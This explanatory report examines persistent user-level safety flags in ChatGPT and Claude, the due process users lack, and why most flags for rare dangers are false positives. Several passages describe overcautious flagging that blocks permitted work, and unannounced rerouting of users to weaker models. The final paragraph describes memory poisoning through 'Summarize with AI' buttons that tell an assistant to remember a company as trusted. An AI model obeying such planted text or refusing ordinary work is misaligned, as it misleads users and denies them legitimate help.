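# Due process for persistent user-level flags in AI assistants with memory

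## What is a persistent flag on a user?

The AI assistants ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. Most of it is kept for convenience, so that users don't have to repeat details such as their job or diet. Some of it is kept for safety, including user-level flags. A user-level flag is a judgement that the company stores about a person or an account, rather than a single message, and that can change how the service treats them later. It might mark someone as a possible danger to others, as a child, or as a past rule-breaker. It is persistent because it remains after the conversation that led to it.

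Companies have a serious reason to keep such flags. A message can look harmless by itself while a pattern across several conversations points to something worse, as OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). A service that judges each message separately will miss the pattern. But a stored judgement can be wrong, and the person it describes may have no way of finding out, which raises the question of what due process the company owes them.

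### Memory, and how a flag differs from it

An assistant's memory is the information it keeps from past conversations to personalise later answers. The underlying language model does not change when someone talks to it. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains that developers instead provide continuity by storing chat logs, summaries of them, or details such as names and preferences, and making these available to the model in later conversations.

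OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two main forms of memory. Saved memories are separate items that the user tells ChatGPT to remember or that the system picks out. The system also builds a broader summary from the chat history and keeps revising it. Claude files what it keeps under individual topics during the chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Users of either assistant can read, correct and delete much of what it remembers.

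Users explicitly request few of the memories that an assistant saves about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 saved memories in the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had obtained their data under EU law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember, store or forget something. The researchers detected requests by searching for such words, so they will have missed some indirect ones, but hardly enough to account for the other 96%. About half of the memories (52%) held psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. Users also don't see everything that is stored. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, researchers who asked about specific attributes recovered around 20% more stored memory than the visible memory pages or general questions did.

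Memory serves the user, who can switch it off, whereas a flag serves the company. That difference in purpose separates them more reliably than whether they hold facts or judgements, or whether users can see them. OpenAI says that even with memory off, it keeps some "limited safety and security uses of context" for the rare cases where it sees a high risk. Those uses extend to temporary chats, which create no memories, so clearing ChatGPT's memory does not necessarily clear a flag.

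Claude has the same split. Anthropic keeps criminal history out of Claude's memory even when the user asks to include it. But in *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic reserves the right to apply stricter filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, which requires some record of who they are.

The two kinds of record can still interact. The automated checks on Claude Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including memory. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that material a user did not type that day can therefore trigger a block.

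### One flag, from conversation to consequence

A flag can pass through five steps: a signal in a conversation, a classifier's score, a stored record, an effect on the service and, sometimes, disclosure to others. In a hypothetical case, a crime novelist spends three weeks asking ChatGPT about poisons.

Her questions are the signal. A single question would probably be allowed, since OpenAI trains ChatGPT to allow for talk of fictional or historical violence, but thirty questions about what a victim would notice and what a coroner would miss form a pattern. Signals can also include a user's behavior. Microsoft offers businesses that build on its Azure OpenAI service a tool that uses both harmful content and the way a user sends requests to assess whether the user is "potentially abusive".

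The score comes next, typically as a number produced by a classifier, a model that sorts messages, conversations or accounts into categories such as "possible violence". The company chooses the threshold that triggers action. A lower threshold catches more people planning a poisoning, but also more novelists writing about one. How many more depends on error rates, which companies seldom publish. OpenAI uses classifiers alongside other tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

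A person or an automated system then has to decide what the score means, and the result is recorded. When an account or conversation is flagged for violence at OpenAI, trained staff review it in context. They can find a violation, escalate the case for closer review, or dismiss it as low risk. A reviewer who sees draft chapters among the questions about poison should dismiss it. OpenAI does not say whether any record of a dismissed flag stays on the account. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, authorised employees there may also confirm or correct the software's decision, but Microsoft skips this human review for customers it has approved for modified monitoring.

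Users are most likely to notice the effect on the service, which varies a great deal. The last step, disclosure to others, is rarer. OpenAI says that most enforcement stays between the company and the user. It notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and it may notify the parents of a teenager whose linked account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI is unlikely to report the novelist to anyone. But if she used a writing tool that her publisher had built on Azure, Microsoft would send its report on potentially abusive users to the publisher.

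### Five kinds of flag

It helps to sort flags by what they do, because the same word covers everything from a slightly guarded answer to permanent exclusion.

The mildest kind of flag makes the assistant more cautious. For example, ChatGPT can draw on short, time-limited notes about earlier risk-related conversations, which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls safety summaries. The model may then refuse details it would otherwise have given, and to the user this may look like any other careful reply.

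A second kind of flag puts the account behind stricter filters or steers it to a weaker model. Anthropic describes "enhanced safety filters", which raise the sensitivity of its detection models for people who repeatedly violate its policies, so a message that passes from one account can be blocked from another. According to an OpenAI help page from June 2026, a high volume of suspect biology or cybersecurity requests could trigger additional checks on every request from the account, whatever its topic. These checks had no fixed duration and slowed answers down, and the user might be offered a retry with a faster, less capable model. The July 2026 version of the page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer has the passage about whole accounts, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ended the practice or only stopped describing it.

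Not every switch to a weaker model involves a flag on the user. When Claude Fable 5's checks block a request, Anthropic usually passes it to a less capable model, tells the user so, and lets them switch back. The content of the request triggers the switch, regardless of who sent it. However, companies have sometimes chosen not to tell users. Anthropic had planned to make Claude less effective on requests aimed at developing frontier language models without notifying users. It apologised and made the restriction visible after an outcry, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in June 2026. Weaker, second-hand evidence suggests that OpenAI also rerouted users without telling them. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted what appears to be a company notice. According to the notice, OpenAI was already rerouting some users away from that coding model and still planned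 to add the messages that would tell them.

The third kind of flag is an inferred status, and the main example is age. ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals that include general topics, when the person uses it and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that the estimate can override the user's stated date of birth and can change after years of adult use. An account classified as a teenager's gets less graphic violence and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Nobody has accused the user of anything, but an adult novelist misclassified this way would still find it hard to write a murder scene.

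The fourth kind is suspension or banning. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, businesses and programmers using its models through the programming interface (API) can lose access for seven days once suspicious activity passes a threshold. If an organisation has not given each user a separate identifier, one person's activity can cut off all of their colleagues. Anthropic can ban Claude accounts for repeated policy violations, breaches of the terms of service, or account creation in an unsupported country, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

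The fifth kind is a link that follows the person to other accounts. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and take steps to detect and stop new ones. A variant applies to people who have never signed up with OpenAI. OpenAI asks businesses that build on its models to send a stable code, called a "safety identifier", for each of their users (*Safety checks*). After a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks that code from its models and tells the business to make sure the blocked person cannot open a new account.

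### What persistence adds to a mistake

Suppose ChatGPT wrongly refuses one of the novelist's questions. She sees the refusal and loses ten minutes rewording the question or checking a forensic textbook, but the mistake affects only that one message.

A flag on her account does more harm than a refusal, even if its effect at any given moment is milder, partly because it can affect unrelated requests. If the system counts poisons as biology, as Anthropic's does with toxicology, then under the rules OpenAI described in June 2026, her research could have slowed down a request for help with a tax form. She would also struggle to connect the two, since the research might have been in a chat from weeks before.

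A flag can also prolong itself, because a more sensitive filter will stop more innocent questions. Anthropic lifts its enhanced filters after a period with few or no violations, and according to OpenAI's June page, new risky activity extended the checks. Anthropic does not specify whether messages that only the stricter filter blocks count as violations. If they do, a novelist who keeps working on her book could stay under the filter until she finishes it.

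*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes how stored memory in AI agents can become "silently authoritative". The system reuses something from a passing exchange as though it were established knowledge, and a temporary failure becomes a lasting one. Much of the paper's evidence comes from research on deliberate attacks, which does not show how often this happens in deployed products, but the same mechanism applies to flags. A person or system that reads "possible poisoning risk" a month later has the label and perhaps not the manuscript. The paper recommends that persistence be "minimal, reviewable, and revocable" by default.

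All of this is a reason to give the novelist a procedure for getting the flag removed, but not a reason to abandon flags. A real poisoner can also spread questions over three weeks, and a system that kept no record across conversations could not link them.

### Due process and the four rights

Due process is the principle that whoever holds power over a person must follow a fair procedure when deciding against them. Mainly, this means telling the person about the decision and the reasons for it, and letting them respond to someone who can change it.

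Lawyers developed due process mainly to restrain governments, and whether a private company owes its users anything similar is debatable. For flags, four rights are at issue. Disclosure, or notice, means telling the user that a flag exists or has had an effect, and why. Correction means changing or annotating a record that is wrong, incomplete or out of date. Expiry is the point at which a flag stops having any effect, which may come before the company deletes the record. Contesting a flag means asking someone to reconsider a decision already made, usually through an appeal. Correction and contest overlap, but the novelist could ask for a note that her questions were research for a book without challenging the company's rule about poisons.

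Users already have some of these rights, but unevenly. An adult whom ChatGPT moves into the teenage category gets an email and can undo the change by showing a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification firm, though some will dislike having to do so. A user under the account-wide checks of June 2026 might see a message on screen and could expect the checks to end at some point, but OpenAI warned that clicking thumbs-down "does not immediately remove account-level checks". Both companies accept appeals against bans. The person behind a blocked safety identifier is in the worst position, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", even if it agrees that the block was a mistake.

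## What do AI companies record, and what can users see or change?

Users' control over an assistant's memory does not extend to most of what companies record for safety. The clearest exception is ChatGPT's estimate of a user's age, which users can look up in their settings and overturn with proof. For most other flags, the company discloses the general practice but gives users no way to check whether they have been flagged.

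Almost all the public evidence comes from the companies' own help pages and announcements, which they rewrite often. Help pages describe how a process is supposed to work but don't show how often it works that way.

### Safety summaries and memory in ChatGPT

Suppose the crime novelist's questions about poisons lead to a safety summary, one of the notes on earlier risk-related conversations that OpenAI announced in May 2026. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI wants each note to include only facts that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should create a note, how much earlier conversation it should draw on, and how long ChatGPT should keep considering that conversation.

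Keeping the summaries factual would not help the novelist much. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's tests, but a note that she "asked repeatedly which poisons a coroner would miss" would be accurate even if it left out that she was writing a novel. If she later asks which drugs are dangerous to combine with her father's heart medication, ChatGPT may read the question in light of that note and refuse to give details.

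OpenAI keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but has not published the period. It also doesn't say whether users can read a summary, correct it, or find out that one affected an answer. OpenAI is considering similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. That would bring in many people whose ordinary work looks like misuse, such as virologists who ask about dangerous viruses and penetration testers who break into computer systems with the owners' permission.

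Users have far more control over memory. In ChatGPT, they can type a correction into the memory summary, or highlight a passage and correct it. Below some answers, ChatGPT lists the past chats, files or emails that contributed. According to OpenAI's help page, the option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, a user must delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other source that repeats it. Even then, OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

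None of these controls, including the switch that turns memory off, affects the safety uses that OpenAI keeps separate from personalisation. The novelist could correct her memory summary to "writes crime fiction" without necessarily changing a safety summary about her. OpenAI has a good reason not to let users delete safety notes, because someone planning a poisoning would delete theirs. This is a much weaker reason to stop the novelist from adding a line about her book.

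### From an automated flag to a ban at OpenAI

Safety summaries change how ChatGPT answers, but OpenAI describes a separate process for deciding whether someone keeps their account. People review automated flags because, OpenAI acknowledges, software can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, which can lead to a police referral. If reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately.

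Other cases start with a warning. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists common reasons, such as harmful content, attempts to get around safety filters, and spam. Further violations can lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation. The user can appeal through a link in the warning email or, failing that, a web form. In the appeal, they can explain the context or report that someone else got into the account. OpenAI promises to respond "as promptly as possible" but sets no deadline, and it doesn't say whether someone other than the original reviewer hears the appeal.

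To appeal, users also need to know what they are accused of. In the forum thread *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer complained that a warning didn't identify the prompt that triggered it or the rule that the prompt broke. The developer was building ordinary business software, with logins, backups and data exports, and did not know what to avoid. This is one person's account of one warning, but if it is accurate, the developer would have had to guess what to contest in an appeal.

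The account-wide checks that OpenAI described in June 2026 were automated, and OpenAI stressed that a notice did not mean it had found a violation. The checks could also carry over between products, so requests in Codex, its coding tool, could slow down answers in ChatGPT. Some older versions of the software showed a blunter notice, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", than the newer "This request requires additional safety checks". The newer wording would mislead someone whose tax question was slow because of last week's research on poisons, since nothing was wrong with the tax question itself. If the system repeatedly blocks a benign request, OpenAI now directs users to its support team and asks for the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

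OpenAI has published even less about a flag it introduced for Astra, a model it considers capable of finding and exploiting unknown security flaws by itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from "accounts assessed as higher risk", and the monitoring systems take in more context about those users. OpenAI does not explain how it assesses an account, whether it tells the account holder, how long the assessment lasts or how to challenge it. Two colleagues could send the same request and get different answers, and the one refused would have no obvious reason to suspect their account.

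The Astra safeguards also partly implement what OpenAI was only considering in May. By September, OpenAI was improving how its cybersecurity safeguards handled context from several conversations, but it did not say whether those safeguards use safety summaries.

People who use OpenAI's models through another company's product learn why they were restricted only if that company tells them. When a business's requests repeatedly look dangerous, OpenAI emails the business a warning and stops its access if the requests continue, usually after seven days. In cybersecurity cases where safety identifiers let OpenAI single out one person, it restricts that person instead, after human review and warnings. OpenAI sends the notices about that person to the business, as Microsoft does with its reports on Azure users.

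### What Anthropic keeps, and for how long

Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about how long it keeps data. When a user deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic normally removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days. But Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* makes an exception for chats that its automated systems flag as violating its usage policy. It may keep the text of those chats for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for them for up to seven. The same periods apply to its commercial products. Anthropic's older *Data input controls and audit* applied the seven-year period to scores in all products without mentioning a flag, so the current rule is narrower on paper.

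An automated flag is enough to start these periods, and Anthropic mentions no exception for mistaken flags. The score can also outlast the chat by five years or more. If Claude's classifiers flagged the novelist's research, an employee in the sixth year might be able to see that the chat scored highly for something dangerous, but not to read the chat and see that it involved the detective. The novelist may have deleted her own copy long before. Anthropic does not specify how it uses old scores, and it may want them only to measure trends or test new classifiers, not to act on them.

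Anthropic lifts the enhanced safety filters it puts on repeat violators after "a period of no or few violations", but it doesn't define "few", say how long the period is, or explain whether it tells the user. It admits that its safety features make mistakes and invites feedback by email, but it doesn't commit to reconsidering a particular user's filter in response.

Someone who receives a warning from Anthropic can dispute it by email. A banned user can fill in an appeal form, which opens only from the banned account. They can also still download their data from that account, although Anthropic may limit the download depending on the violation. The data is useful for an appeal because the chats are the best evidence of what the person was doing. If Anthropic has paused an organisation for unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can click a separate "Request a review"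 button without having to argue that they personally did nothing wrong.

Information about an account can also work in the user's favour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "account trust signals" among the things the company uses to block fewer legitimate requests. The same toxicology question might therefore pass when sent from one account but cause a switch to a weaker model when sent from another. Anthropic does not list the signals or explain how users can see their standing. For an account without these signals, the effect would resemble a mild flag, even though nobody has accused the user of anything.

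### Age estimates

ChatGPT's age estimate comes closest to giving users all the rights they lack with the other flags. OpenAI sends users an email and shows them a prompt when it moves them into the teenage category, and they can see the category in their account settings. They cannot edit their date of birth there, but adults can correct the category through Persona, an outside firm that checks selfies and identity documents. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account, so the correction lasts. People can also email OpenAI to object to the use of their data for age prediction.

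Adults can still have trouble removing the teenage protections. A failed age check can leave them on, and after too many failed attempts the user has to contact support, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. In Italy, where OpenAI requires verification, it deactivated accounts whose owners missed the deadline. Owners can regain access by passing an age check run by the payments company Stripe, but this doesn't change their age category, so an adult in the teenage category must then pass a second check, with Persona, to remove the protections.

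Google also estimates users' ages on YouTube. If its model classifies a user as under 18, YouTube automatically applies its protections for teenagers, regardless of the birthdate on the account.

An adult mistaken for a minor loses access to some kinds of roleplay on ChatGPT but can lose their whole account on Claude, because Claude is open only to adults. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and automatically deactivate their accounts.

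Seamus (2026) wrote in *Help with age verification* that Anthropic had paused his account because it took him for a child, and that the face check repeatedly failed to determine his age. The verification link would expire after 28 days, and he understood that he would then lose his chance to appeal and all his chats and memory. He posted on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple products. Selfie checks can be hard for people who cannot see whether their face is in the frame, so a company that relies on them needs to offer another way to verify age.

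Claude's mobile app also blocks people identified as under 18 by Apple's or Google's app store. Under new laws in some US states, the stores verify users' ages and share the results with developers, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. If the store has someone's age wrong, that person must correct it with the store.

An incorrect age flag is unusually easy to correct because a user can prove they are 18 with a passport. No document can show whether someone intends to poison anyone, so a user flagged for dangerous intent can only offer context, such as a manuscript or an employer's letter, and needs a person to assess it.

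### Cyber access tiers and weaker models

In cybersecurity, the companies can use proof of identity and profession as a partial substitute for proof of intent. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. The lower one, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on some models, but reduced refusals on Astra require Daybreak Red. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and an identity check, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. Approval makes work such as analysing malware easier, but OpenAI still blocks activities such as stealing passwords and breaking into other people's systems.

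Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as investigating attacks and analysing malware. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test security, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, with up to 25 approved users. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government.

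Vetting can also remove a flag. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, described how OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests in Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cybersecurity skills. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of a user's requests until the user gained trusted access or the restriction expired. Users could see the switch from a notice in the product and the model name in the logs. Vaughan, an outside developer, wrote this in April 2026. OpenAI's page confirms that users may see a message when they are switched to a fallback model, but it does not describe rerouting for a whole account.

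This is an odd kind of appeal, because the user shows that they are the kind of person allowed to do such things, not that the flag was wrong. It works for a security professional with a hardware key and a passport. A hobbyist who triggered the classifier while fixing a login page may not qualify, and the novelist would not, though they have done no more wrong than the professional.

The vetting decisions also have weak safeguards. If an applicant remains ineligible after a failed check, OpenAI's support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue users while correcting a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but those users had to reapply for access under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining it.

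Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though Red Team reviews have been running late. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Approved users can still have requests blocked by mistake. In September 2026, a member of the programme posted an email in which Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting suspected false positives and promised that its team would "review the specific block". Ordinary Claude users can report a mistaken switch to a weaker model, but Anthropic describes these reports as a way to improve its safeguards and does not promise to review the user's own request. These users may also be charged for a mistaken block, because Anthropic charges for some requests,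 including in biology, that it blocks before Claude answers. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and only in the categories where it says its false positive rates are lowest.

People who never applied for special access can also face identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users for identification as part of "routine platform integrity checks" or for other safety reasons. A user who gets a request can't tell whether it is routine or the result of a flag.

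### How the flags compare

In the table, "not stated" means that the company's published descriptions leave the question open, which is not the same as a no.

| Kind of flag | Is the user told? | Can they see it? | Can they correct it? | When does it end? | How can they appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summary (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | After a "limited time"; length not stated | Not stated |
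| "Higher risk" account on Astra (OpenAI) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Account-wide checks, as of June 2026 (OpenAI) | Sometimes, by an on-screen message | Not stated | Not stated | After a temporary period that new risky activity extends | Contact support |
| Rerouting of all Codex requests (OpenAI, as Vaughan described it) | Yes, by a notice in the product | Model name appears in logs | By gaining trusted access | On gaining trusted access, or when the restriction lapses | Feedback command in Codex |
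| Teenage age category (OpenAI) | Yes, by email and prompt | Yes, in settings | Yes, by proving age | On proof of age, or when OpenAI determines the user is 18 | Age check, then support |
| Loss of API access over cybersecurity (OpenAI) | The business receives an error | Not stated | Not stated | After seven days | Contact support |
| Blocked safety identifier (OpenAI) | The business receives a notice | Not stated | No; OpenAI cannot unblock it | Not stated | Not stated |
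| Account ban (OpenAI) | Yes, usually by email | Yes, access stops | Only by appeal | Not stated | Link in the email, or web form |
| Enhanced safety filters (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | After a period with no or few violations | Not stated; feedback by email |
| Stored classification score (Anthropic) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Within seven years | Not stated |
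| Suspected under-18 account (Anthropic) | By email, in Seamus's case | Yes, access stops | By proving age | On proof of age | Before the verification link expires, in Seamus's case |
| Account ban (Anthropic) | Yes, at login | Yes, access stops | Only by appeal | Not stated | Form, from the banned account |

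## How often are such flags wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published how many users they flag by mistake. The number could be high even if their classifiers are very good, because dangerous users are rare. A small error rate among the harmless majority can produce more false flags than there are dangerous users.

### Why most flags for a rare danger are false

Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000,000 users pose a serious risk to others. A classifier correctly flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which produces 90 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. The classifier's precision, the share of flagged users who are dangerous, is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. If it flags the crime novelist, she is one of the roughly 1,000 harmless users flagged.

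These rates are invented, but OpenAI accepts the principle. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting unsafe conversations to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rarity as in the example. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones when a disease is that rare. OpenAI tolerates some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases.

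Human review can greatly improve precision. If reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and only 5% of the false ones, 81 dangerous and 50 harmless users remain flagged, and precision rises to about 62%, but the classifier and the reviewers together now miss 19 of the 100 dangerous users. The gain also depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they upheld 30% of the false flags, precision would reach only 21%.

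Reviewers may not do as well as 5%. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, and deciding from a chat log whether a stranger is dangerous is hardly easier than rating an answer. *The Gray Area* (2026), which examined disagreements among Reddit moderators, found that the contested cases were also harder for AI models. Reviewers may therefore be least reliable on the conversations that are also hard for the classifier.

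Precision also varies with the kind of danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The table applies the same imaginary classifier and reviewers to those rates.

| Users who fit the category, per million | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Precision after human review |
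|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (serious risk to others, hypothetical) | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% | 62% |
| 700 (possible psychosis or mania) | 630 | About 1,000 | 39% | 92% |
| 1,500 (possible suicidal planning or intent) | 1,350 | About 1,000 | 57% | 96% |

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. A company that extends a method from suicide risk to something much rarer, such as building a biological weapon, should expect a much larger share of its flags to be false, even if the new classifier is just as accurate.

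### How errors accumulate

Persistence also lets errors accumulate, because each conversation is a new chance to flag a user wrongly. Suppose the system wrongly flags a harmless user in only 0.01% of conversations. Over 500 conversations, which someone who chats daily will reach in under a year and a half, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500, or about 4.9%. Among a million such users, almost 49,000 would be wrongly flagged at least once. How many of them carry a flag at any one time depends on how long flags last.

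This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one conversation doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. This is clearly false for the novelist, because if the classifier misclassifies her research on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday.

Suppose instead that all the false flags fall on the 1% of harmless users whose work or hobbies resemble misuse, such as novelists and toxicologists, and that the system wrongly flags 1% of their conversations. The average across all harmless users is still 0.01% per conversation. After 500 conversations each, only about 1% of harmless users have had a false flag, rather than 4.9%. But over 99% of the users in the affected group have had at least one, and they have had five on average.

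A rule that waits for repeated flags before acting protects harmless users very well if errors are independent, since only 0.12% of them would ever get a second false flag, but if errors are concentrated in the unlucky group, about 96% of its members would get one. The second flag would look like confirmation, even though it came from the same classifier making the same error about the same innocent habit.

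Detections tend to cluster in practice. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for risky chatbot behaviour, such as claiming to have emotions, in 705 conversations. A behaviour detected in one response was roughly 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as usual to be detected in the next. These detections included correct ones as well as mistakes, and they concerned the chatbot's behaviour within a conversation. Still, a company that assumes its errors are independent would need to show that they don't cluster in the same way.

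### What OpenAI's tests of safety summaries measured

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, gave the intended safe response more often after the update that introduced safety summaries, in cases where the signs of danger were spread over several conversations. OpenAI reports an improvement of 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rates, so 52% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 91%.

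OpenAI designed the conversations in these tests to emulate high-risk situations, where caution is the right response, so a system that treated every user as a suspect would probably also score well. Measuring false positives would require conversations that look dangerous but aren't, such as three weeks of questions from a crime novelist.

OpenAI also checked the summaries, in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 4.93 for relevance. If the scale starts at 1, an average of 4.34 could mean that nearly all the summaries contain a small mistake, or that five in six are perfect and the sixth gets the lowest possible score. The second case would be much worse for the people concerned, and OpenAI has not published the distribution of scores.

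In another test on everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about the typical user, but if the system writes summaries about only one user in a thousand, even serious harm to those users would barely change the average.

None of these results include the number of users who have a note about them but were never at risk, which is the figure that matters most for due process. OpenAI could estimate it by having clinicians read the conversations behind a random sample of notes.

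### What happens when detectors disagree

A company might hope to reduce errors by requiring two detectors to agree. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) offer a partial test of this idea in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* They ran two detectors over about 1.5 million messages that people sent to 25 chatbots in 2023. One was a list of word patterns for hostility towards the assistant, including insults, threats and attempts to override its rules. The other used the harassment and hate flags from OpenAI's moderation tool.

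The two detectors barely agreed. Only 10% of the messages that matched the word list also had a harassment or hate flag. Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence of error than it may seem, because the detectors measured different things. The moderation tool is designed to detect toxic content, and much of what it flagged was requests for racist jokes and similar material, not abuse of the assistant. But a reviewer who finds "harassment" on someone's account months later may not know whether it means toxic content or abuse of the assistant.

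Zeng and colleagues also had an AI model judge samples of the flagged messages, and one of the researchers rechecked some of its verdicts. The model upheld 82% of the word list's flags for attempts to override the assistant's rules, but only 49% of its flags for threats and 12% for profanity. Fiction, role-play, quotations and translation requests counted as false positives.

Flags were more often right when both detectors agreed. Of the messages that only the moderation tool flagged for harassment or hate, 8% were hostility aimed at the assistant, compared with 35% of those that both detectors flagged. About two-thirds of the flags from both were still wrong, mostly on erotica and role-play full of swearing. A second detector adds little protection against the kind of text that both wrongly flag. The exact rates won't carry over to ordinary users, because these chats came from a site where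 people compare and test chatbots, and one of the detectors was a crude word list.

Two models can label the same post differently even when they apply the same rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared two related models, Llama 4 and Llama Guard, on the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard, which is specialised for safety, often missed targeted insults that the policy explicitly covered and that Llama 4 correctly labelled as rude. Whether a user gets a flag can therefore depend on which model the company uses.

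### Measuring the assistant instead of the user

A mistaken detection does less harm if the company doesn't attach it to a person. In November 2026, Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft made a proposal with this advantage. They would monitor the assistant's responses for eight behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious, asking the user to stay for the assistant's own sake, and presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships.

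Their main reason is that psychological harm depends on a user's circumstances, which the company usually can't see, but it can see what its assistant wrote and can change the assistant. They warn that detections are not evidence of harm to any individual and should not be used "to make judgments about specific users or conversations".

The paper's best detector uses a lightweight classifier to screen every response, then a language model to judge the ones that look suspicious. On test data labeled by humans, 86% of its detections were correct, and it caught 76% of the real cases. On real conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, an estimated 76% of its detections were correct. For the classifier alone, that share fell from 76% on the test data to an estimated 38% on Replika. The Replika estimates come from a sample of only 100 detections, but the drop is a good reason not to rely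 on a company's test results alone.

Such monitoring could replace some user-level flags, mainly where the worry is that the assistant is making someone worse. It would not identify someone planning a poisoning, because a correct answer about toxicology looks the same whoever asked for it, and the evidence of intent is in the user's messages. To notice a pattern that points to violence, a company has to look at the user, and it will sometimes misjudge them.

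### Mistakes that come with memory

An account's record can attribute one person's actions to another. Suppose the novelist shares her account with her husband, a nurse who asks about overdoses. The system may treat them as one person interested in both undetectable poisons and fatal doses, although neither has asked anything unusual for their work. Hacked accounts create a similar problem, so it matters that OpenAI lets users say in an appeal that someone else accessed their account.

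The systems that look for hacked accounts make mistakes too. In November 2026, a developer reported that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, one of its AI products. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed its anti-hijacking systems. Google also said that people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity lose access only to that service, and only after a warning. By then, other developers had started asking whether it was safe to use Gemini on their main account. One case can't show how common such errors are, but it shows how easily people can draw the wrong lesson from a ban when they don't know the reason for it.

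AI assistants can misread even everyday conversation. One person interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) had been chatting about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the model treated it as a request for medical advice. Both the users and the mental health professionals in the study wanted chatbots to ask clarifying questions before refusing. If the assistant asked and the system stored the answer with the flag, a later reviewer would have an innocent explanation to check, although a user planning a poisoning could lie and claim to be writing a novel.

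Outsiders can also plant false information in an assistant's memory. Security researchers at Microsoft found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the user's assistant with a prompt that asks for a summary of the page but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Users may never notice the new memory. In 60 days of checking links in emails, the researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies.

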